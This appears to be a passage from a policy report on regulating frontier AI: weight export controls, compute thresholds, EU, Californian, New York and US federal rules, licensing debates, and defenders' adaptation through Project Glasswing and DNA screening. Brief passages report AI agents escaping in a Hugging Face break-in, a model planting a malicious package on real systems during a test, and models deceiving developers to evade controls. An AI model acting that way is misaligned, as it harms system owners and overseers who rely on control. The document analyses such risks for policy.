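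The US government would face constitutional limits if it tried to impose secrecy. Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment's protection of speech probably covers the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Classifying AI research would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it is published, which American courts very rarely allow. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system for them include First Amendment protections. These limits apply only to the government, so a company can still keep its own research secret.

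### Export controls on weights

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and extended its controls to weights on 13 January 2025. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule required a licence to send weights anywhere in the world if they belonged to a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), the rule also covered some weights produced abroad and included a warning to American cloud companies about foreign firms that trained a model through a US subsidiary and then took the weights home.

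Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that, besides published weights, the rule exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, even those above the threshold. This avoided pointless controls on abilities that anyone could download. It also meant that a foreign developer could have ended the controls on an American company's weights by publishing the weights of a more powerful model.

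A licence requirement does little to prevent theft, because thieves don't apply for licences. The rule's strict security conditions for storing the most advanced American weights abroad were more useful for that purpose. Companies never had to meet them, because the government withdrew the rule in May 2025, days before most of its requirements were due to take effect, so there is no record of how well they would have worked. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that the withdrawal left the underlying export laws in place. The government relied on those laws for its June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

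Export licensing cannot control weights once a developer has published them, so the government would need the kind of chokepoint Khawam has in mind. Hardware is the most obvious candidate. *The Open Weight Paradox* compares weights to encryption software, which spreads as easily as any other file, and contrasts them with centrifuges, which inspectors can trace. It recommends checks on the chips that run models and legal liability for companies that distribute open-weight models commercially. Chip controls could limit how many copies of a model a hostile state can run, but would barely affect a criminal who needs one copy for a week.

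Distribution platforms are another chokepoint. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls them the natural place to control access to a published model and its many variants. It describes two ways to recognise variants that users have renamed and retrained. A developer can put a watermark in the weights that survives modification, or an investigator can infer which base model a variant descends from. Watermarking requires the developer's cooperation before release, so American officials could not count on finding a watermark in a Chinese model. Investigators can trace a variant's descent without the developer's help, since anyone can download the original for comparison.

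## Which models the law covers and what it demands

Besides controlling where weights may go, governments can tell a developer how to test, protect and report on its own models. Such rules would make little sense for a hobbyist's chatbot, so a law needs a trigger that separates frontier models from the rest. Lawmakers have mostly chosen training compute, which a developer can estimate before it starts:

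training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the network does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), then about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024 with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

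This is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 but well under half of California's threshold of 10^26. A model of this size would reach the European threshold after training on about 4 trillion tokens and California's after about 41 trillion.

The formula covers only pre-training, but California's frontier law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), also counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Meta could have used another 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama further before reaching the threshold. The law seems not to cover someone who downloads a model above the threshold and fine-tunes it with little computing power, because it applies only to developers that themselves use, or intend to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold.

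### Compute, capability or company size

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review these definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the result. A test based on compute does well on all three. Developers have to plan their chips and budget in advance, and auditors can check a cloud company's invoices.

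Compute does much worse as a measure of danger. The white paper mentioned a figure of 10^26 FLOP in July 2023. If algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, as they did in image recognition, an ability that took that much compute then would take only about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP by December 2026, less than half the European threshold. Epoch AI's estimates for real models suggest the same problem. GPT-5, at a speculative 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would fall below California's threshold. Kimi K2.5, which had a similar score on Epoch AI's general index, would fall below both California's and Europe's.

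Distillation widens this gap because the total for a new model excludes the computing used to train the model it learned from. The total also excludes computing at the time of use, so a developer could stay just under the threshold and let its model reason for hours. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a similar objection in 2024 when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, partly because smaller models might prove just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. He then convened a group of experts on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). A year later, he signed a law with the same compute threshold but lighter duties.

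Legislators would have to keep raising the threshold as the leading developers spend more if they want to cover only those developers. They would have to lower it as training becomes more efficient if they want to keep covering equally dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would let officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. California's legislators warned in their findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

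A trigger based on capability would avoid these difficulties. The US government adopted one in June 2026 for its voluntary reviews, which cover models that do well enough on a classified test of hacking skill. Such a test can catch a small, distilled or unusually efficient model. But the developer learns whether a model is covered only after training it, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. Because the test is secret, outsiders cannot check whether officials apply it fairly.

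The third option, which Ball and Ramakrishnan favour, is to look at the company. Lawmakers have mostly combined this with compute:

| Rule | Which models | Who has the heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP, or named by the European Commission | Every developer of such a model |
| California and New York | Above 10^26 FLOP | Companies with annual revenue above $500 million |
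| US executive order, June 2026 | Above a classified level of hacking skill | Nobody, since taking part is voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Above 10^26 FLOP | Companies with revenue above $50 million that spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years |

Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A start-up with billions from investors but no revenue could train a frontier model and still avoid California's heavier duties. The bill's spending test comes closer to measuring what a developer can build, but its revenue condition would exempt the same start-up.

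### The European rules

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and it gave the Commission power to fine them from 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025, including Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to make those models comply. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the separate duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to choose staff.

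The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed this threshold or will pass it. The developer can argue that the model is not dangerous despite its size, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or reach. The European threshold is therefore a first filter, much as the 2023 white paper suggested.

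Developers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Act excuses open-source developers from some of its documentation duties, but not if their model poses systemic risk. So Meta could not avoid the rules for a model of Llama's size by releasing it as open source.

A Code of Practice from July 2025 explains in detail how to meet these duties. It is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, but a developer that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies in some other way. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before release, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. They normally have to use independent evaluators. They must also protect their models' weights against insiders and non-state attackers, which is roughly what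 RAND's third security level covers.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An amendment in March 2026 brought the RAISE Act's definitions close to California's. The New York details below come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. In both states, most duties fall on large developers, while smaller ones mainly have to publish a short report on each new model and report serious incidents.

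| Duty | EU Act and Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory, normally with outside evaluators | As the developer's own framework provides | As in California |
| Publication | Full reports go to the AI Office, with summaries for the public where needed | Safety framework, and a report on each new model | As in California |
| Security | Protect the weights and the machines that hold them | Describe how the company protects unreleased weights | As in California |
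| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | General EU whistleblower law | No retaliation against staff who manage these risks, and an anonymous internal channel | No section of its own |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

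The main difference is that SB 53 lets the developer decide what is safe enough. The law lists ten subjects that a safety framework must address, including capability thresholds, outside assessment and risks from internal use, but sets no minimum standard for any of them. The developer writes its own promises and faces a fine if it breaks them. It can also weaken them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore could not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, as it did in February 2026, but the law does make it harder for a company to quietly ignore a promise.

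Both states define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Risks from information that anyone can find elsewhere do not count, but California does not apply this exception if the only other source is another foundation model. This partly blocks the argument that releasing a dangerous model adds no risk because a rival has already released an equally capable one. The FRONTIER Act's summary excludes publicly available assistance without this limit, so the argument might succeed under federal law.

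California's law defines a reportable incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only above the high threshold for such risks. The only other reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

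Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package on 15 real systems in a cyber test. On this wording, Anthropic probably did not have to report it, because it injured nobody and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. OpenAI might have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, but only if its agents' escape counted as deceiving the company. New York's shorter deadline would make no difference, because the state's definition of a reportable incident is nearly the same. The European code covers more, including serious cybersecurity breaches, which developers have to report within five days.

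California also requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The requirement covers models before release, when most other rules do not yet apply. The public will not see these summaries or individual incident reports. The office will publish anonymous totals each year from January 2027, and New York will do the same from 2028.

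California's fines are small for the companies that would pay them. One violation could cost a company at the $500 million revenue threshold 0.2% of its annual revenue. A company with revenue of $50 billion would risk $1 million in California and up to $1.5 billion in Europe. Bad publicity and the prospect of stricter laws may be stronger reasons to comply.

New York has created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write further reporting and publication rules. The office can demand more information without new legislation, but this leaves developers less certain about what they will have to disclose. It can only recommend changes to the Act itself, including to the narrow definition of an incident. Illinois legislators went further with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire independent auditors, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*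 explains.

### China's rules

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and set no compute threshold. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. If the service produces illegal content, the provider has to stop it, correct the model and report the matter.

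These measures give officials a say before a public launch, which neither California nor New York does. But they mainly target what a service tells its users, including content that the government considers a threat to its authority. They exclude research and internal use that reaches no public users, so they would not cover a hacking model that a company kept for itself. The draft export controls of October 2026 and the tiered reviews that Cheung and Wang expect would address dangerous capabilities more directly.

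### American federal policy up to June 2026

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, how they protected its weights and what their safety tests found. This was the first federal measure to give the government the kind of visibility into AI development that the white paper had recommended three months earlier. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

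For the next year and a half, federal policy mainly aimed to prevent regulation. Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal in July 2025. In December, Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, which Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* describes as a forerunner of his June 2026 order.

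Executive Order 14409 was signed on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary scheme. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score highly enough on a classified benchmark to be "covered frontier models". Developers may ask for a decision while they are still developing a model. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before any release to trusted partners, and choose those partners together with officials.

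An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. If open-weight models are about five and a half months behind, a review that delays a closed model by a month while its competitors carry on would take away nearly a fifth of its partners' head start. But the government may find a weakness in the safeguards before anyone can exploit it. The order also created a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate their searches for software flaws and distribute the fixes, which could make the head start more useful.

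The order states that it authorises no mandatory licence or approval for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to force Fable 5 offline. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group the government had vetted. A commentator at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had predicted that the scheme would become compulsory in practice, and claimed vindication in the think tank's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

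Anthropic responded to its suspension by promising officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to help test them. It also asked for these arrangements to become binding rules that apply equally to every frontier developer.

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had been allowed to read it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to AISI, which did not test Fable 5.1 before its release in September. Companies that have not seen the framework can hardly challenge how officials interpret it, and the public cannot judge whether the reviews are strict enough.

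### The bills of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, in June. In July they introduced its frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. Much of the bill copies California's law, including its requirements for safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. Unlike California's law, the bill would have a new Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for the frameworks, and it would count the theft of model weights as an incident even if nobody was injured.

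The bill would also require companies with revenue above $5 billion that had spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years to hire a private inspector, a licensed "independent verification organization". The inspector could ask for unredacted records at any time, and would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh the risk that remained. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary.

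These inspectors could examine a company more closely than a small government office could. But the company would choose and presumably pay them, so the bill would have Congress's audit office report each year on whether they were independent. Their standard is also hard to apply, because there is no agreed way to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of an epidemic.

The Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and require a written finding, and any renewal would require a new finding. The government would have to state what would end the order and, if the company asked, justify it at a hearing. The order would also be subject to review in a federal court.

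Anthropic had none of these protections in June, when it received a letter with about 90 minutes' notice. The bill would make emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But it might not have prevented the suspension of Fable 5, because the Commerce Secretary gave a different reason, the danger that foreign military intelligence services would use the models. A future official could also give that reason instead of catastrophic risk.

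In return for these federal duties, the bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports. The June draft limited this override of state law to three years, while the July summary gives no end date. States could still regulate how people use AI. Developers would spend less complying with one national rule than with several state ones. But if Congress passed a weak law, or officials did not enforce it, California could no longer make up for that with its own rules.

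Senators were negotiating a broader bill by September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report that the bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. A duty of care would let courts consider whether a company had acted reasonably, even where no specific rule applied. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill.

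OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines it provision by provision. Anthropic circulated a confidential bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The bill would not have required evaluators to be licensed, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic later promised to rewrite that wording.

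### What became of the 2023 proposals

Of the measures that Anderljung and colleagues recommended in their white paper, lawmakers have most readily adopted those on disclosure:

| Proposal | EU | California and New York | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert safety standards | Code of Practice, voluntary | Developers write their own | Minimum requirements, in a bill |
| Visibility for regulators | Yes | Yes, in New York from January 2027 | Voluntary |
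| Outside scrutiny | In the Code, with exceptions | Developers disclose how far they used it | Licensed inspectors, in a bill |
| Fines | Yes | Yes | In a bill |
| Power to stop a model | Yes, including recall | No | In a bill; export law in June 2026 |
| Licence before training or release | No | No | No |

No law in the table adopts the paper's advice to avoid large jumps in capability between model generations. Such a rule would be very hard to enforce, because nobody can measure the size of a jump until the model exists.

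### The argument about licensing

Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers, a company may release a model unless the government shows that it is dangerous. A licensing system would reverse the usual burden of proof by making the company wait until an agency was satisfied that the model was safe. When the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is for a new model, the company could release it under the emergency powers but not under a licensing system.

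Critics worry that established companies would use such a system to their advantage. Application costs fall hardest on small firms. A $5 million application cost would add 0.5% to the expenses of a developer that spends $1 billion and 5% to those of one that spends $100 million. Thresholds can limit this harm, and the existing laws already put their heaviest duties on the largest companies.

Influence over the rules is harder to limit. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that large companies saw the White House framework while open-source developers mostly did not. OpenAI and Anthropic have also drafted laws that would govern them. Their proposals may be sensible, and they know the technology better than most legislators, but future start-ups cannot take part in these discussions. This is a good argument for publishing the rules, but a weaker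 one against licensing, because the companies gained their advantage under an officially voluntary scheme.

The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, warns that a regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. The institute prefers CAISI's existing voluntary tests, for which companies could hand over a model a few weeks before release without any new law. The suspension of Fable 5 supports the warning, since the government had already quarrelled with Anthropic over military uses of its models, although the government brought about the suspension without a licensing law.

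Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* draws the opposite lesson from the same event, calling the result the worst version of licensing because officials acted after the release, without a formal test or an agreed threshold. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the later framework as voluntary "in name only". If officials are going to block models anyway, a statute with published criteria, deadlines and appeals would restrain them more than improvisation does. Just Security notes that courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit system with no basis in law, so Congress would have to pass the statute.

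The weak evidence about frontier risks was a strong objection in 2023. The objection is much weaker now for hacking, since models have completed attacks on simulated networks and broken into real companies. It is still serious for biology, because nobody has shown that a model enables a novice to make a working weapon. A licensing agency would also have to rely on the same tests as developers, and passing those tests does little to show that a model is safe. The agency would therefore approve some dangerous models and delay many harmless ones.

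The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues from the same weakness that governments should act earlier, by defining which systems are too risky to build and demanding safety guarantees before training begins. Unlike a licence to release, this would deal with theft and internal use. But it would require officials to judge a model from forecasts, which have been even less reliable than tests. For now, such a rule could work better for conditions that an inspector can check in advance, such as security and monitoring, than for predictions of a model's future capabilities.

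The case for licensing is strongest where a mistake cannot be undone. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours, so an emergency power may be enough for a hosted model if the government notices the danger in time. Approval in advance matters more for a highly capable open-weight model, because nobody can switch it off. Yet the federal scheme that Dahlkamp and colleagues described reviews only closed models.

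## Preparing society for capabilities that will spread

A licence, a filter or a secure server can delay the spread of a capability, but so far open-weight models have matched closed ones within months. On this view, the benefits of restriction outweigh its drawbacks only if somebody uses the delay to make the capability less dangerous.

### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what people could do with that time. It traces harm through five steps: a developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Most AI policy acts on the first two steps. Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" for measures that act on the last three. The term comes from climate policy, where it means coping with a warmer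 world, as distinct from cutting emissions.

In one example, a criminal uses a model to write convincing emails to a company's staff and steal its secrets. The company can make the attempt harder by hiding staff contact details, and the threat of prosecution can deter the criminal (avoidance). It can train staff to spot such emails and restrict access to its most sensitive files, so that the emails are less likely to work (defence). It can keep false documents on its servers, so that a successful thief gains less (remedy). For an attack on a power grid, remedies include spare capacity and plans for rapid repair.

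These measures work whether the attacker used an open-weight model, a stolen one or a jailbroken one. They also don't restrict legitimate users, whereas a filter on virology hinders students as well as terrorists. But they shift much of the burden from the developer to the people its model might endanger. Bernardi and colleagues did not estimate how well any particular measure would work.

### The adaptation buffer

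Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) for the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

According to Toner, a government can follow the most advanced models by watching the few companies with the largest computing clusters. Keeping a fixed ability from everyone, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid, is a different goal that requires watching more people every year, because the ability keeps getting cheaper. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to investigate anyone with a large enough plot of land.

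Defenders have more time to prepare for a dangerous capability if it spreads later or if evaluators predict it earlier. Suppose open-weight models are six months behind the most capable models. If evaluators predict a capability six months before the first model has it, defenders get a year to prepare, compared with six months if nobody predicts it. Claude Mythos Preview arrived about seven months ahead of Epoch AI's trend, so defenders who planned by that trend lost more time than a typical open-weight lag would have given them.

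### Nonproliferation or resilience

Toner was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had argued earlier in 2025 for keeping catastrophic capabilities away from terrorists and other malicious actors. She describes their strategy as tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models. The usual argument for such a strategy is that somebody will attempt a massively harmful attack, society is not ready to prevent it, and a single success could kill thousands or millions of people. Toner broadly accepts these premises and disputes only the conclusion that governments must restrict access indefinitely.

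Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also prefer resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They argued for it in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" and again in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, a physical material that is hard to do without, so a government determined to stop the spread would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to capable closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. One breakthrough in cheap training could still defeat these restrictions, leaving a country that had relied on them unprepared.

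Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is automated tools for finding software flaws, such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it crash. These tools have outperformed people for years and anyone can download them, yet people came to use them mainly for defense. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet's early years were rough, with teenagers bringing down leading shopping sites. The precedent is also limited because a fuzzer mostly finds crashes, while Mythos Preview can also write the exploit, which used to require rare skills.

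Resilience also needs far more people to cooperate. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to work together, and thousands of hospitals and utilities have to change how they operate. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government is not known for doing this well. Supporters of nonproliferation can fairly object that resilience measures don't protect anyone until they are funded.

In practice, the two sides are closer than their labels suggest. Toner wants to keep the present delay before open release, and Kapoor and Narayanan think testing models before release could give defenders useful time. Toner also finds that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of only a year or two. The value of a delay depends on what defenders get done during it, and Project Glasswing provides the best evidence of this so far.

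### How many flaws Glasswing fixed

Partners in Anthropic's restricted programme, such as Microsoft and Cisco, found flaws in their own products, while Anthropic found flaws in open-source projects and reported them to the maintainers. Outsiders can follow only the open-source work. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard, and Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, preserves the first totals.

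| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Between these dates, maintainers received about 150 reports a week and patched about 23. At that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic sent no more. This estimate is rough because some reports are wrong or concern bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, and Anthropic misses some repairs that maintainers make without announcing them. Anthropic also reports the most serious flaws first, so the patches may have removed more than 12% of the danger.

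The programme's critics use a lower figure. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws, only 15 more than in September. Anthropic's dashboard total rose by 208 over the same period. VulnCheck's researcher Garrity had already complained that the two records did not match, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). KIberblick checked VulnCheck's analysis in *Glasswing* (2026) and found some of the criticism justified, but thought some of it read more into Anthropic's numbers than they support. By Anthropic's own count, most of the flaws it has reported remain open.

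Anthropic's partners found far more flaws than Anthropic did in open-source code. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Anthropic counted at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, based on a survey of some partners. That figure doesn't show how many the partners repaired. In June, the security expert Schneier had objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that the company was asking people to trust data they could not check.

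VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. This may mean that most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that defenders fixed them first, which was the purpose of the project.

### Why repair is slower than discovery

A model can produce candidate flaws much faster than people can check them. Anthropic sends some of them to outside security firms, which reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainer. By November these firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94% as real. But 3,225 of the 5,087 flaws reported by then had gone straight to maintainers, who had to do the checking themselves.

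The maintainer then has to design a repair that doesn't break anything else. Many maintainers are volunteers, and they were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. In May the company said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but only 75 of the 530 it had reported were patched by then, so the average probably leaves out the slowest cases.

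Reports also differ in quality. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same flaws. In October Anthropic began offering free opt-in scans to open-source projects. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that human checking had become the bottleneck. VulnCheck objects that the service passes this work to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, for instance, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had nine left to assess.

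Companies that own their code can fix flaws much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, about 30 times the weekly rate of the open-source work. These customers could check and approve repairs themselves, and their flaws may have been easier to fix. More funding for open-source security could narrow the gap. Anthropic's $35 million fund will pay for patching, automation and designs that rule out whole classes of attack, according to TNW (2026). Automated repairs still need review because AI-written patches can introduce new flaws.

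### Hurried repairs

A patch protects nobody until users install it, and installing it quickly carries its own risk. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within days of one another. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. Microsoft partly blamed a failure during a server upgrade. The Trump administration found "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them.

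The outages are therefore weak evidence about AI. The one most closely connected to AI was the National Security Agency's, which the director of national intelligence attributed to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a more general warning from former security officials that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase downtime if staff aren't careful.

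Some extra failures are likely even if everyone is careful. If one change in a thousand causes an outage, an organisation that makes five times as many changes will have five times as many outages. One Palo Alto Networks release in spring contained over five times the usual number of patches. Anthropic advises organisations to spend less time testing updates, but also recommends measures that don't depend on any one patch, such as safer default settings and a second proof of identity at login. A hospital that can restore its systems within an hour can accept the risk of patching faster than one that needs a week.

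### Repairs compared with the lag

AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. In July, it estimated the lag in hacking at four to seven months. The software industry's normal timetable for disclosing flaws takes up much of that time. By convention, researchers wait 90 days after discovering a flaw before they publish it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users have time to update.

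Defenders had had Mythos Preview for almost seven months when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The new model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. About seven in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers were still unpatched. Nobody has shown that Kimi K3.1 Pro can find the same flaws, but the defenders' head start had largely run out.

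The restriction still helped, because partners used the time to secure products that billions of people rely on. Without the restriction, attackers could have begun working in April to exploit the same flaws. But another month of delay helps a company that repairs hundreds of flaws in that time much more than it helps a volunteer who repairs two.

### Biology and the screening of DNA orders

Defenders have an advantage in biology that they lack in software, because an attacker with perfect instructions for making a virus still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The materials may include synthetic DNA, which specialist companies make to order. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, screening is avoidance, and it works even if the attacker's model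 has no safeguards. Toner recommends better screening, as do Kapoor and Narayanan.

Screening has gaps, however. An attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, so even screening by 95% of suppliers may not be enough. An attacker might also split an order between companies, or ask for a sequence that no database lists as dangerous. Governments can close some of these gaps by making screening compulsory and having suppliers share information, but they need other countries to do the same.

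If screening fails, the remaining defences are slow to put in place. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. A government could buy masks within months, but nobody knows when, or whether, research will produce a universal flu vaccine. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, though it is still unproven that models can do this.

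A partial defence also helps less against biological attacks than against cyberattacks. Suppose ten groups each attempt an attack, and defenders have a 90% chance of stopping each one. If the attacks target the computers of separate hospitals, the defence reduces the expected damage by 90%. If each attack would release a pathogen that spreads worldwide, there is still a 65% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.9^10), and one may be enough to cause a pandemic.

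### Where adaptation can replace restriction

Society can rely largely on adaptation rather than restriction to deal with fraud and with attacks on software that its owner can repair and update quickly. Each attack usually does limited damage, and defenders can use the same models. One Glasswing bank, for example, used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Permanently limiting such abilities would greatly hinder legitimate users and protect the public for only a few months longer.

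Adaptation could work for volunteer-run software, hospitals and power grids, but it is not happening fast enough. Restricting models is still useful there if governments and developers pay for repairs in the meantime, but without that funding, a delay mostly postpones the damage.

Society cannot yet rely on adaptation instead of restricting models that could help people develop pandemic pathogens. For adaptation to be enough, screening would have to cover nearly every supplier, and countries would need defences they could deploy before an outbreak spread. Developers can also restrict this capability more effectively than they can restrict hacking capabilities, by filtering their training data.

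Toner leaves out of her argument the danger of AI systems escaping human control. People have long experience of criminals with better tools, but they have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves.
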